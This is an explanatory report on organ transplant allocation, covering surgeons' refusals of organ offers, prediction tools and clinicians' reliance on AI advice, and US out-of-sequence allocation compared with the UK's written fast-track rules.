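Some of the variation in acceptance is associated with patients' race. *Lost in Transplantation* (Adam, Bermea and colleagues) examined how US physicians responded to offers. According to a summary from MIT, the data covered more than 160,000 candidates between 2010 and 2020. For liver offers, the odds of acceptance were 7% lower for Black patients than for white patients, and for lung offers they were 20% lower. A medical difference missing from the data may explain these gaps, so they don't prove bias. But removing race from the score that ranks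 patients would not close a gap that arises after the ranking.

### Patients who die after a refusal

*Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes* (Husain, King and colleagues, 2019) followed 280,041 US kidney candidates who had received at least one offer. About 30% died or left the waiting list before getting a transplant. Patients who received a deceased donor's kidney had a median of 17 offers over 422 days. Most of those who died waiting had also received many offers, with a median of 16 over 651 days.

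The 30% figure includes people who left the list alive, so it doesn't measure how many patients died because of refusals. Some of the patients were probably too ill for surgery when the offers came, and many of the kidneys may have been poor. A fair estimate of the harm would compare patients whose centres declined kidneys with similar patients whose centres accepted similar ones.

Choi and colleagues came closer to this for hearts. Each 10% increase in a centre's adjusted acceptance rate was associated with 27% lower mortality among its waiting patients, and five-year results after transplant were no worse. Centres that accept more offers may also look after waiting patients better, which would explain part of the association. The result also doesn't apply directly to the whole country, because a heart that one centre newly accepts might otherwise have gone to a patient elsewhere. Accepting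 more hearts reduces total deaths only if those hearts would have gone unused or if they go to patients who need them more.

In simulations by Anagnostides and colleagues, US heart allocation added considerably more years of life when centres refused fewer offers. That result depends on their weak model of how long a heart will last, which they fitted only to hearts that surgeons had accepted.

Waiting can also be safe. *Renal allograft survival rates in kidneys initially declined for paediatric transplantation* covers 204 UK children whose centres declined a kidney for them between 2009 and 2014. One died waiting, and 171 (84%) later had a working transplant. The median wait after a declined offer was 198 days. Children generally get high priority for kidneys, so their doctors could expect another offer reasonably soon, but an adult with many antibodies can't count on one.

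### Repeated offers in the UK liver scheme

In the first 90 months of the UK's national liver scheme, NHS Blood and Transplant recorded 28,659 offers, of which 9,915 (35%) were for a named patient. Most of the others let the centre choose the patient. The median number of named offers was two per donor and two per patient, and the maximum was 18 for one donor and 34 for one patient.

A long run of refusals is weak evidence that a liver is unusable. Of the named offers, 6,788 (68%) were for livers that surgeons eventually transplanted. Some of these offers were accepted, but many must have been refused before another team used the liver. A further 2,006 livers went to "fast-track" offering after centres had declined them at every earlier stage, and 777 of those (39%) were transplanted.

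Sixty-nine patients received 11 or more offers. Of these, 46 received between 11 and 13, and five received more than 20. The 69 patients were spread over seven centres, so one unusually cautious team can't explain them all. The repeated offers are partly a result of the ranking, because a patient with a very high Transplant Benefit Score stays near the top after a refusal. If that patient needs an unusually small liver, the surgeon will keep getting offers of ordinary-sized ones.

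Ten of the 69 patients (14%) were on the list for variant syndromes, a group that made up about 8% of adults joining the ordinary waiting list. The variant list ranks patients by waiting time, so the same person would stay at the top however many livers the centre declined. The counts don't distinguish patients who were waiting for a suitable liver from those whose surgeons were too selective, and the two groups need opposite remedies.

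It is unclear whether offering livers to named patients made refusals more common. Mehew and colleagues found that the odds of a liver going unused were 24% higher for brain-death (DBD) donors after the scheme began in March 2018. But the odds also rose by 27% for circulatory-death (DCD) donors, whose offering rules had not changed. Something other than the scheme, such as donors being older or sicker in ways the model missed, probably explains much of the rise.

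### Refusal codes and automatic filters

A US centre that declines an organ must choose a reason from a list of codes. Husain and colleagues found that concerns about the organ or donor accounted for 92.6% of refusals. This figure is less informative than it seems because "quality" can mean that no surgeon should use the kidney, that it would suit an older patient but not this one, or that the surgeon would prefer not to operate that night and chose a reason nobody would question. OPTN has since made its list more specific, but the codes are still chosen by busy staff and may not reflect the actual reason for a refusal.

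According to *The ETKidney simulator* (2025), a centre in Eurotransplant can decline a kidney for the named candidate and remain open to offers for its other patients, or decline it for the whole centre. In the Dutch survey, respondents accepted 40% of the kidneys for the selected patient, but 51% when they could also give the kidney to a patient of their own choice. Nearly a fifth of the refusals therefore depended on the match between kidney and patient, and not on the kidney alone. After a whole-centre refusal, a suitable patient further down the list at that centre loses the kidney without being considered individually.

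Automatic offer filters screen out some offers before anyone at the transplant centre sees them. A US kidney centre might set one to exclude kidneys from donors over 65 that have already spent 15 hours in cold storage. The centre's patients affected by the filter still appear on the match run, unlike patients whose acceptance criteria rule out the donor, but the software bypasses them. Filters spare staff pointless night calls and get a kidney sooner to a centre that might use it.

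OPTN's system can suggest filters based on the kidney offers a centre has turned down before. This works well if the centre had good reasons for declining them and its practice stays the same. If it hires a surgeon willing to accept a wider range of kidneys, however, the filter will keep screening out kidneys that the new surgeon would want. The centre's record won't reveal the problem, because the centre can't accept offers it no longer receives.

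Like narrow acceptance criteria, filters can make a centre look less selective. The Alliance explains that the US measure of offer acceptance counts only organs that are eventually transplanted, and leaves out bypasses caused by filters. Suppose a centre accepts 20 of the 100 kidney offers that count towards its rate, or 20%. If it filters out 40 of the kidneys it would have refused, its rate rises to 33% with no extra transplants. The official measure adjusts for the difficulty of each offer, which should reduce this effect. The centre also deserves some credit for no longer delaying those 40 kidneys. Filters are legitimate, unlike the falsified criteria alleged in Houston, but patients may be just as unaware of them.

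### Tools for deciding whether to wait

Several groups have tried to replace guesses about the next offer with forecasts. In 2017 Bertsimas and colleagues published a model that used a US patient's blood group, waiting time, location and earlier offers to predict whether the patient would be offered a better kidney within 3, 6 or 12 months. The model covered only p and w in the comparison above, so the surgeon still had to judge how much better the later kidney would be. MIT Sloan reported at the time that the researchers hoped to offer the tool to hospitals and build an app for doctors and patients.

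In 2018, Wey and colleagues used past transplants to estimate what would happen if a centre accepted a kidney, and the records of similar patients whose centres had declined offers to estimate what would happen if it declined. For most declined offers, accepting would have given the patient a better chance of being alive with a working kidney three years later. The advantage was smaller or absent for poorer-quality kidneys, and for patients with high priority or a good local supply of donors.

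A group at Oxford is developing a UK version. Its model predicts transplant, removal from the waiting list and death. These are competing outcomes, meaning that one can prevent another. A patient who gets a transplant, for example, can no longer die on the waiting list. If statisticians treated transplanted patients as if their records had simply ended, they would estimate the risk of death in a world without transplants, which is higher than the risk a waiting patient faces. Modelling the outcomes together avoids this mistake. According to the University of Oxford's project page, *Transplant*, researchers trained the model on 20 years of UK registry data. Each prediction comes with the factors behind it and a measure of uncertainty meant to show clinicians when to look more closely.

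The Oxford researchers also interviewed 14 kidney recipients and 10 clinicians, and most welcomed the idea of AI helping with these decisions. The patients had all received a transplant, so the interviews missed people whose centres were still declining offers for them. The researchers plan to produce a simple website for patients and clinicians.

In the US, clinicians can already see forecasts in DonorNet, the national offer system. UNOS's *Available now* (2023) announced the mobile phone display, covering adult kidney patients, in January of that year. UNOS's *Now available* (2024) added the desktop version, which opens from a link on the match run. It shows the time by which 50% and 90% of similar patients would get another offer with a KDPI below 30, or below 50, and the patient's risk of dying during that wait. UNOS describes two underlying models, one for the time to the next offer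 and one for survival over three years without a transplant.

The display doesn't recommend a decision, but it isn't entirely neutral. OPTN's *Predictive Analytics in DonorNet* states that one aim is to increase offer acceptance. That is reasonable if centres refuse too many kidneys, but clinicians should know that the designers had this aim.

| Tool | Reported accuracy | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bertsimas and colleagues, 2017 | AUC about 0.87 for predicting a better offer, tested in the ten most populous OPO areas | Research tool; no sign of routine use |
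| Wey and colleagues, 2018 | AUC 0.69 for graft survival and for patient survival after a declined offer | Research tool; no sign of routine use |
| Oxford competing-outcomes model | Tests on US and Australasian data under way | In development |
| US predictive display | No public validation figures evident | Available in DonorNet |

The first AUC is much higher than the second partly because survival is harder to predict than whether another offer will arrive. Offers depend largely on allocation rules and the local supply of donors, which a model can learn from records, whereas survival depends on illnesses and accidents that are not yet in the records. An earlier Oxford paper, *Predicting graft and patient outcomes following kidney transplantation using interpretable machine learning*, reported a similar limit. Its neural networks reached a concordance of 0.63 for graft failure and 0.79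 for death, about the same as an ordinary Cox model.

### The outcome nobody observes

All these models are missing the same data. If a surgeon declines a kidney and no one else transplants it, researchers can't observe how it would have performed. They can study accepted organs, but surgeons accepted those because they looked promising, so the findings may not apply to declined ones.

Suppose 100 kidneys come from donors aged over 70. Surgeons accept the 30 that look best, and 27 of these (90%) are working a year later. Of the 70 they declined, 50 would also have worked, though nobody can know this. The true success rate for all 100 is 77%, but a model trained only on donor age and the outcomes of the transplanted kidneys will predict 90%. That prediction is too high for the kind of kidney that surgeons reject, which is where they might most want advice. The same data also don't show the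 opposite mistake of declining good kidneys, which happened 50 times here.

Statisticians can correct for this if the registry records the factors that led surgeons to decline, but not if surgeons declined because of how the kidney looked or something the retrieving surgeon said.

Mehew and colleagues included declined livers in their index, but this doesn't fill the gap because the index estimates whether a liver will go unused, which they call "perceived marginality". Among DBD donors, hepatitis C multiplied the odds of non-use by 25. That reflects how surgeons regarded such livers between 2016 and 2020, and drugs can now cure the infection in most patients. Blood group AB multiplied the odds by four, probably because few waiting patients can take an AB liver. Neither figure measures how well the liver would work. The researchers intend the index for adjusting studies of organ use, which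 is a sound purpose. If surgeons treated it as a quality score, they could decline livers because similar ones had been declined before.

Other centres transplant some declined organs, such as the 777 fast-tracked UK livers, so it is possible to see how those organs perform. But the second surgeon chose the liver for a patient who might tolerate it, so its success doesn't prove that the first surgeon was wrong to refuse it for a different patient.

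The wide disagreement among clinicians could help researchers measure the effect of accepting borderline organs. If the choice of on-call doctor is close to random, they can compare patients whose offers reached a willing doctor with similar patients whose offers reached a cautious one. This comparison would not cover organs that every doctor refuses. *Using Linked Health Service Data in Multimodal Modeling of Kidney Transplant Waitlist*, the protocol for a simpler study planned in Australia, sets out how researchers will measure the time to the next offer, the time to a better one, and deaths after a refusal. The results should improve forecasts of what happens to patients who wait, but they can't show how the declined kidney would have done.

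### How transplant clinicians respond to a forecast

After the Dutch specialists had answered, Schutter and colleagues showed them the risk calculated by a prediction model and asked again. Across the six cases, 13.9% of decisions changed, 6.1% to acceptance and 7.8% to refusal. Agreement rose only slightly, from a kappa of 0.13 to 0.19.

| Case | Doctors' average estimate of risk | Model's estimate | Accepted before | Accepted after |
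|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 23% | 58.9% | 76.8% |
| 2 | 58% | 41% | 26.3% | 28.1% |
| 6 | 43% | 55% | 66.1% | 44.6% |

In case 2 the model's estimate was almost as far below the doctors' as in case 1, yet hardly any of them changed their minds. They may have distrusted the model, or they may have still considered a 41% risk too high, in which case their response was consistent. The model's concordance was only 0.63, as the researchers had told the doctors, so following it closely would be hard to justify. However, the doctors became slightly more certain on average after seeing its estimate.

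*An experiment on the impact of predictive analytics on kidney offers acceptance* (McCulloh, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) tested forecasts like those in the US display on 53 kidney transplant professionals. They agreed with each other more and were more confident when they saw the likely time to a better offer and the patient's risk of death. A graph of the patient's survival made their decisions faster without changing them. They also agreed more when the same facts about risk were described as a loss rather than a gain, so wording alone can increase agreement among doctors.

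Neither experiment can measure over-reliance (following a wrong forecast) or unjustified rejection (ignoring a correct one). Measuring either requires a correct answer to compare decisions with, and nobody knows how most declined kidneys would have performed. Greater agreement can't substitute for that answer, because participants could all agree on a mistake.

A larger test was under way in April 2026. *Evaluating the Influence of AI Support on Surgeon Decision-Making in Kidney Transplant* (Getahun, 2026) describes 18 simulated offers that surgeons judge without AI, with AI advice beforehand, or with AI advice after an initial decision. In *The Influence of AI Support on Surgeons’ Decision-Making in Kidney Transplant Cases*, Getahun, Babaee and colleagues expect advice afterwards to produce better decisions and advice beforehand to save time. The AI gives the probability that a centre would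 accept the kidney for that patient. Such forecasts can help an OPO decide whom to call, but they are an odd guide for a surgeon because they largely reflect what other surgeons have done. If the advice brings decisions closer to past practice, that won't show that the decisions improved.

### Evidence from outside transplantation

The closest recent evidence on wrong AI advice comes from intensive care. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) presented 228 US physicians with difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance, so the physicians' choices could be compared with correct answers, which the transplant experiments lacked.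 The AI was often wrong on these cases, although it had done well on sepsis patients overall.

| What the physician saw | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats differed clearly from no advice, so the improvement to 56.3% could be chance. But physicians given a single recommendation did far better than they would have done by simply following it. They still showed some over-reliance, choosing the AI's exact plan in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the shift was about as large when the advice was poor. Physicians often avoided a bad decision by adjusting a poor recommendation to a neighbouring plan, such as one with slightly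 more fluid or less of a drug. Mistaken warnings also did harm. When the AI wrongly listed a good treatment as one to avoid, physicians chose it less often (4.1% compared with 15.5%).

A surgeon must either accept or decline an offered liver, although the surgeon can sometimes ask for another test or consider a different patient. This leaves less room to adjust than physicians had in the sepsis experiment, so surgeons may not be able to correct poor advice in the same way. An AI warning against a donor organ resembles the "options to avoid" format, and a false warning could lead a surgeon to decline a good organ and never learn of the mistake.

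Other clinical research also raises concerns about wrong advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that incorrect recommendations substantially lowered clinicians' performance and that individuals often couldn't tell good recommendations from bad. More experienced clinicians tended to trust AI less. Explanations helped in some studies, but in others they made people more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found problems such as over-reliance in 10 of 57 studies. It also found the opposite, with clinicians dismissing alerts or losing trust after seeing a single system make errors within its expected range.

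Experience corrects both habits only if doctors learn from results. In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiments, physicians saw AI suggestions alongside what happened to patients who did or didn't receive a treatment, and they struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. The tasks were much simpler than real practice, and nobody told the physicians whether the AI had passed any tests. But they could at least see the outcomes, whereas a transplant surgeon may wait years to learn whether accepting a kidney was wise, and usually never learns whether declining one was a mistake.

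## Bypassing or suspending the ranked list

Out-of-sequence allocation, in which an OPO violates OPTN policy by departing from the match run, accounted for almost one in five US transplants from deceased donors in 2024. In the UK, NHSBT also sometimes stops offering livers in ranked order, but it has written down when its staff should do so.

### Why staff leave the match run

A kidney deteriorates while it sits on ice, and every refusal adds to the wait. A surgeon who gets a late offer may decline it because the kidney has been on ice for many hours or because it has already been refused many times. About one in five donated organs in the US goes unused, usually because nobody found a recipient in time, according to KSAT's *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (2026). Calling a centre that often accepts difficult kidneys is an obvious way to save time.

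Federal regulators also grade OPOs partly on how many of their organs surgeons transplant, and an OPO with poor grades can lose its territory. A kidney earns the OPO the same credit whether it goes to the third patient on the list or the three-thousandth. OPOs argue that surgeons, not they, decide whether to use an organ, and some have sued to block closures. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the rule of 3 November 2026 keeps this grading and will probably open 35 service areas to competition.

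### How one kidney skips hundreds of patients

Suppose an OPO offers a donor's two kidneys from one match run. A surgeon accepts the left kidney for patient 9, but the ten centres listing the first 28 patients all decline the right one. The OPO's staff phone another centre that has taken similar kidneys before. That centre accepts and chooses patient 462 as the recipient. Staff enter a bypass code for the 433 people in between, whose centres may never learn that a kidney was available. This example is invented, but its positions match the national medians for such cases.

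OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* lists five codes that identify such placements. The counts below come from *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) and cover kidneys transplanted from match runs between 2020 and 2024. Each record is one patient's entry on one match run, so a patient can appear many times.

| Code | Reason as it appears in the system | Records |
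|---|---|---|
| 861 | Operational – OPO | 271,566 |
| 862 | Donor medical urgency | 3,675 |
| 863 | Offer not made due to expedited placement attempt | 13,759,329 |
| 887 | Not offered – expedited placement | Not in the study |
| 799 | Other (specify) | 1,057,286 that mention a bypass |

Code 863 makes up 91% of the records in the table. An auditor can learn from it that staff were trying to place the kidney quickly, but not why they thought they had to.

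Code 799 is harder to audit because staff type their own reason. Researchers find the relevant entries by searching for "expedited", "aggressive", "open offer" or "out of sequence", so they would miss a bypass that staff described as "surgeon request". The code also has legitimate uses. For example, if an OPO has to generate a second match run, staff may use it to skip patients whose centres already refused the organ on the first. Someone therefore has to read the entries one by one. HRSA (2025) told the OPTN that "Other, specify" codes had appeared in about 10% of match runs at the start of 2021 and more than 30% a year later.

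Even a complete set of codes wouldn't show exactly when staff stopped following the ranked list. OPOs have 30 days to finish the record, and OPTN acknowledges that its system lacks reliable times for events around organ recovery.

Some bypasses leave no bypass code. In one kind of "open offer", a centre accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup patient. The OPO typically changes the first patient's "yes" to a "no", according to HRSA's December 2025 letter on altered offer responses. Yu and colleagues think their count may be too low for a similar reason, because in some open offers centres have to enter refusals where a bypass code would be more accurate.

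### How common it is

Several official and academic figures exist, and they measure different things. *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, in Becker's Hospital Review, includes the 2024 figure for all organs and the June 2025 figure. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report*, dated January 2026, provides the most recent one.

| Rate | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
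| 19% | 2024 | Share of all transplants from deceased donors |
| 22.6% | 2024 | Share of kidney transplants from deceased donors |
| 15.2% | June 2025 | Share of allocations, six types of organ |
| 15.5% | December 2024 to November 2025 | Rate at the median OPO, all organs |

The all-organ figures of 19%, 15.2% and 15.5% aren't directly comparable, so they don't establish a fall followed by a slight rise. A share of allocations differs from a share of transplants because one allocation can involve two organs, such as a kidney and a pancreas for the same patient. The 15.5% is the median rate among 55 OPOs, which gives a small OPO as much weight as a large one. The OPO in HRSA's sample is hypothetical, but the national medians appear to be real.

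Out-of-sequence allocation has probably fallen since early 2025. In April 2026, OPTN said that early data indicated a reduction, but gave no rate. The Lung Transplant Foundation and its allies claimed in February that the problem had "largely resolved itself" for lungs. HRSA's report casts some doubt on this. The median OPO still placed 10.7% of lungs out of sequence in the year to November 2025, although a yearly figure could hide a steep fall in the last few months. The corresponding medians were 18.5% for kidneys, 16.1% for livers and 4.9% for hearts.

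The earlier rise is much clearer. Yu and colleagues counted 328 out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, a fourteenfold increase. By 2024, every OPO was allocating kidneys out of sequence.

### Two kidneys from one donor

If OPOs bypass patients because a kidney is hard to place, the donor's other kidney should usually be hard to place too. Yu and colleagues tested this with 8,544 donors who had at least one kidney transplanted out of sequence. For about half of them (4,313), the other kidney went to a patient in the normal order. Comparing the two kidneys from each of these donors controls for the donor's age, health and medical history.

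| | Kidney placed in sequence | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's place on the match run (median) | 9 | 462 |
| Time without a blood supply (median) | 19.4 hours | 24.1 hours |
| Recipient's age (median) | 57 | 60 |
| Female recipients | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Transplanted before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
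| Years on dialysis, for the rest (median) | 4.7 | 2.7 |

Patients and kidneys did about equally well in both groups. After adjustment, recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys had 0.84 times the hazard of death of other recipients (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.02) and 0.87 times the hazard of losing the kidney (0.70 to 1.08). These results are only mildly reassuring about the extra five hours on ice, because the adjustment covered age, diabetes, insurance and several other factors, but not time on dialysis. People who have spent less time on dialysis tend to do better after a transplant, which could have offset some harm from the delay.

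Yu and colleagues argue that poor quality can't explain most of these bypasses, since a surgeon had accepted the donor's other kidney early in the match run. They also point out that only 14.8% of the out-of-sequence kidneys in 2024 went to the centre that had taken the first one, though that centre would seem the obvious one to call. However, a centre willing to accept one kidney of doubtful quality may not want both.

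The pairs aren't perfectly matched, either. One kidney may have a cyst, a damaged artery or a bad biopsy, and the national data don't record such injuries and abnormalities. Anatomy may have influenced some of the choices, because 58% of the out-of-sequence kidneys were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be more awkward to implant. If anatomy played no part, the share should be close to 50%.

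In 2020, the first bypass code for these kidneys appeared at patient 393 on the median match run, and by 2024 it appeared at patient 28. The median number of centres that had received offers before the first bypass fell much less, from 14 to 10. New kidney rules in March 2021 replaced local areas with circles of 250 nautical miles around the donor hospital, which may have mixed more centres into the top of each list. The time an OPO takes depends mainly on how many centres it has to wait for, so the drop from 393 to 28 exaggerates the change in behaviour. Even so, refusals from ten centres don't mean a kidney is unusable, especially when some surgeons' objections applied only to their own patient. Such objections were more common when staff left the order before patient 100.

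A smaller study has similar results and similar gaps. Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026), in *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, compared 89 recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys at the University of Wisconsin with 409 other recipients. The out-of-sequence group was older and had waited less time, 996 days on average against 1,399. The groups didn't differ significantly in race or sex. Four-year graft survival was 90.1% in the out-of-sequence group and 85.2% in the comparison group, but with so few patients the true effect could be anything from a large benefit to a moderate harm. Average kidney function over the first year was slightly lower in the out-of-sequence group. The hospital's records didn't show why any of the 89 kidneys were allocated out of sequence.

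### Does bypassing save organs?

None of these results shows whether the kidneys would otherwise have gone unused. Both studies include only transplanted kidneys, so they leave out any that staff tried and failed to place out of sequence.

HRSA's sample report has the same problem. Its hypothetical OPO placed 156 organs out of sequence, and surgeons transplanted at least 154 of them. But the dataset leaves out organs that no centre accepted. An OPO could bypass patients for 300 organs, find centres to accept only half of them, and still appear to have a success rate near 100%.

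OPTN's main argument against bypassing the list is that non-use has risen along with out-of-sequence allocation. This suggests that bypassing hasn't solved non-use, but it doesn't show that bypassing fails to help. If donors are getting older and sicker, OPOs will have more hard-to-place kidneys, and both figures will rise even if every bypass saves an organ.

Comparisons between OPOs have the same problem. OPTN cites a study by Adler and colleagues in which the quarter of OPOs that bypassed the list most often did so for 20.9% of transplanted kidneys. OPOs that bypassed more also tended to have lower-quality kidneys and more donors after circulatory death, so they might waste more kidneys than other OPOs even if bypassing reduces waste. ConsultantLive reported in November 2025 on a liver study that left the effect of bypassing on organ use for future research.

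Switching to willing centres should be judged by how many more kidneys are transplanted than if staff had continued down the match run from the same point. Suppose 100 kidneys have each been refused by ten centres. If staff continue down the match run, surgeons will transplant 70 of them, and if staff switch to willing centres, surgeons will transplant 80. An OPO that switches can report 80 transplants, but only 10 of those kidneys would otherwise have gone unused. The other 70 would have been transplanted anyway, usually into somebody higher on the list. Whether 10 extra transplants justify 70 changes of recipient is a moral question, but answering it requires the actual numbers.

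A randomised trial could find them. When a kidney reached an agreed point, such as the tenth centre's refusal, a computer would randomly assign it to the normal order or a faster route. Researchers would count every kidney, including those nobody accepted. They would need about 290 kidneys in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the example. Reaching that number wouldn't take long, since there were more than 4,500 out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2024.

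Researchers could use the federal crackdown as a weaker but quicker test. If some OPOs cut back sharply on bypassing in 2025 and others hardly changed, researchers could check whether non-use of similar kidneys rose more at the OPOs that cut back. They would need data on organs that nobody accepted, and OPTN has not recorded those data consistently.

### Discretion or favouritism

People who defend bypassing think the rules are too slow for the organs now available. Leaders of OPTN's Operations and Safety Committee said it was an attempt to reduce non-use in a system that can't cope with increasingly complex donors. They added that another federal agency, CMS, encourages OPOs to pursue those donors. Critics accept part of this argument. Joel Adler, a transplant surgeon who worked on the paired-kidney study, said in an interview alongside Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective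 Than In-Sequence?*, that there is "very little debate" about the need for some rescue route.

The argument against bypassing the list is that nobody outside the OPO can tell whether it did so to save an organ from being wasted or as a favour. A New York Times investigation, syndicated as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), describes Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old who had spent nearly a decade on the kidney list. He was first on the match run for a well-matched kidney, but it went to a middle-aged man 3,557 places below him. Becker's Hospital Review's summary of the investigation, *Organ groups, hospitals skirt transplant waiting lists*, reports that more than a dozen hospitals kept private "hot lists" of preferred patients for organs offered outside the ranked order. The committee that reviewed these placements closed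 more than 99.5% of cases without action.

The Times also found that, over five years, more than 1,200 people died after OPOs skipped them near the top of a list. Their surgeons never got the chance to accept or decline the organ. Many might have declined it, so the figure is not a count of deaths caused by bypassing.

Some of the differences between recipients in the paired study would arise even without favouritism. The kidney match run ranks people higher if they have waited a long time or have many antibodies, so anyone chosen from further down will tend to have waited less. Pregnancy can cause antibodies, which may explain some of the shortage of women. Surgeons who must find a recipient that night will also prefer a patient who is healthy, easy to match and able to reach the hospital quickly. The differences in private insurance and education are harder to explain this way, though both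 may be associated with being listed early, before dialysis. The pattern would probably persist even if every surgeon and coordinator acted honestly, but that does not make the result fair to the people the OPO skipped.

HRSA now tells each OPO which hospitals receive most of its out-of-sequence organs. In the sample report, one hospital receives 6.4% of them but only 2.7% of the OPO's organs overall. An auditor should ask about that difference, but the hospital may be good at using difficult organs. A better test would be whether the OPO still offered it out-of-sequence organs when another hospital with an equal record was closer.

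The dispute also conflates two decisions that could be separated. An OPO may need to choose a willing centre to save a kidney, but it's much less clear that the centre needs to choose freely among its patients. A rule could require the centre to consider its own patients in match-run order and record a medical or practical reason for each one it skips. This would keep most of the speed and make a hot list much harder to use.

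### The federal directive and what came of it

On 21 February 2025, after seeing a summary of the Times's findings, the US government ordered the OPTN to bring out-of-sequence allocation under control. The government asked for clearer allocation rules, a plan to make members comply, openness about any approved variances for faster placement, and a public tool showing how often OPOs skip patients. It also asked for a ban on "batched" organ offers and an audit of the "Other, specify" codes.

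OPOs had often cited a federal provision on wasted organs, 42 CFR 121.7(f), to justify bypassing the list. The health department told the OPTN that this provision lets only transplant centres, not OPOs, redirect an organ, and only if it would otherwise go to waste. On that reading, a centre may use a kidney for someone else if the intended recipient turns out to be too ill, but an OPO can't skip 400 people because it expects them all to refuse.

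OPTN replied on 31 March with a plan that allowed 14 to 19 months just to revise the refusal and bypass codes. Its compliance committee objected that an audit of free-text codes alone would miss obvious cases under code 863. The committee was right, because so many of the kidney records carry that code.

HRSA started with measurement. It demanded a definition that analysts could apply to the data, and OPTN (2025) sent a proposal in June. The public dashboard followed on 27 August. HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool* presents it as a way for patients, clinicians and researchers to help spot patterns. HRSA also produces monthly reports on each OPO but doesn't publish them, because the numbers are so small that readers could identify patients.

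Changing how OPOs place kidneys has been slower. In January 2026, OPTN's Board discussed a standard expedited route, with set criteria for which kidneys may use it and strict time limits for decisions. The Board also considered "concurrent acceptance", under which several centres would assess a kidney on this route at the same time. The kidney would go to the highest-ranked patient whose centre accepted it. If 20 centres had the same hour to answer, the OPO could finish in about an hour and still follow the ranking. But many surgeons would be woken to assess a kidney they had little chance of getting, and some might accept without much thought.

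By April, a working group had drafted criteria for the expedited route, a definition of an organ offer and a framework for audits. Some parts were paused because they depended on new computer systems. The Board's summary records no vote to adopt the route. In January, all of these proposals were still described as conceptual, with legal review and public comment to come. The reforms in use by then were the definition of out-of-sequence allocation, the dashboard and the monthly reports.

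Deciding which kidneys qualify will be difficult. CMS tried to define a "medically complex organ" in its 2026 rule and gave up, partly because commenters couldn't agree on what medical complexity means. A count of refusals, a time limit or a model's prediction could serve as the trigger instead. *Fixing a Mismatch* proposes avoiding the problem by giving older local patients priority for older donors' kidneys from the start. The official order would then match what surgeons already do out of sequence. That might work medically, but the government objected to explicit age matching when OPTN proposed it for the 2014 kidney rules.

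### Written triggers in the UK

The UK has had a formal faster route for livers throughout the life of its national scheme. Once a trigger is met, NHSBT offers the liver to centres instead of to named patients. A working group revised the triggers in a paper for the Liver Advisory Group in 2020, with the aim of sending fewer livers down this route:

| Trigger for livers from brain-death donors | Original rule | Working group's revision |
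|---|---|---|
| Refusals because of the donor or the organ | 3 centres | 7 named patients |
| Time since formal offers began | 5 hours | No time limit |
| Refusal late in the process | Once retrieval has begun | Once surgeons have clamped the donor's blood vessels |
| A super-urgent transplant falls through | Once retrieval has begun | After clamping; before that, the liver returns to the ranked order |

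Refusals for seven patients involve a median of four centres, more than half of the seven UK liver centres. Dropping the five-hour rule seems sensible, because a slow reply from one hospital could otherwise make patients lower on the list lose their turn. It also helps that NHSBT's offering staff, who have no clinical training, can apply most of these rules by counting. They still have to know whether a refusal was about the liver or something else, such as a lack of theatre space, so the group wanted centres' reasons recorded more thoroughly.

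The revised rules also give priority for the liver to the centre that has done the fewest liver transplants in the previous four weeks. This is a crude way to find the patient who needs the liver most, but a coordinator can't use it to favour a friend.

In the scheme's first 90 months, NHSBT fast-tracked 2,006 livers, and surgeons transplanted 777 of them through this route. Those 777 made up about 16% of all UK transplants from brain-death liver donors. The median US OPO places almost the same share of its livers out of sequence. The measures differ, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the UK doesn't keep to its ranking much more strictly than the US does. However, anyone can check a British fast-track offer against a rule, which isn't true of out-of-sequence placements in the US.

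The fast-track route may not have saved all 777 livers, because the surgeon for the eighth patient might have accepted a liver after seven refusals. The UK evidence is still somewhat better than the American, since NHS Blood and Transplant also counts the 1,229 fast-tracked livers that nobody transplanted.

### Fifteen weeks without named patients

On 27 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, NHSBT's medical team and the chair of the Liver Advisory Group agreed to suspend a central part of the liver scheme. A centre that received an offer for a named patient could use the liver for any of its clinically urgent patients. NHSBT also stopped holding back a kidney from the same donor when one of the top three patients needed both organs. Named offers resumed on 9 July.

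There were good reasons to bypass or suspend the ranked list. A surgeon knew if the hospital had run out of intensive care beds, or if an operation had become far more dangerous for a patient who could safely wait. The Transplant Benefit Score did not account for either.

UK surgeons carried out 140 planned liver transplants in adults during those 15 weeks, roughly a third fewer than expected from the year before the scheme began. The pandemic is a much more likely cause of the fall than the change in offering. NHSBT left the period out of part of its later analysis of offers, so it's hard to say which patients gained or lost when centres took over the choice.

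This set aside the ranked list on a larger scale than any single American bypass, but it raises fewer worries about favouritism because identifiable people made the decision, it applied to every centre at once, and NHSBT published the dates. The main risk of favouritism was within each centre, where surgeons chose among their own patients much as they do for livers from circulatory-death donors.

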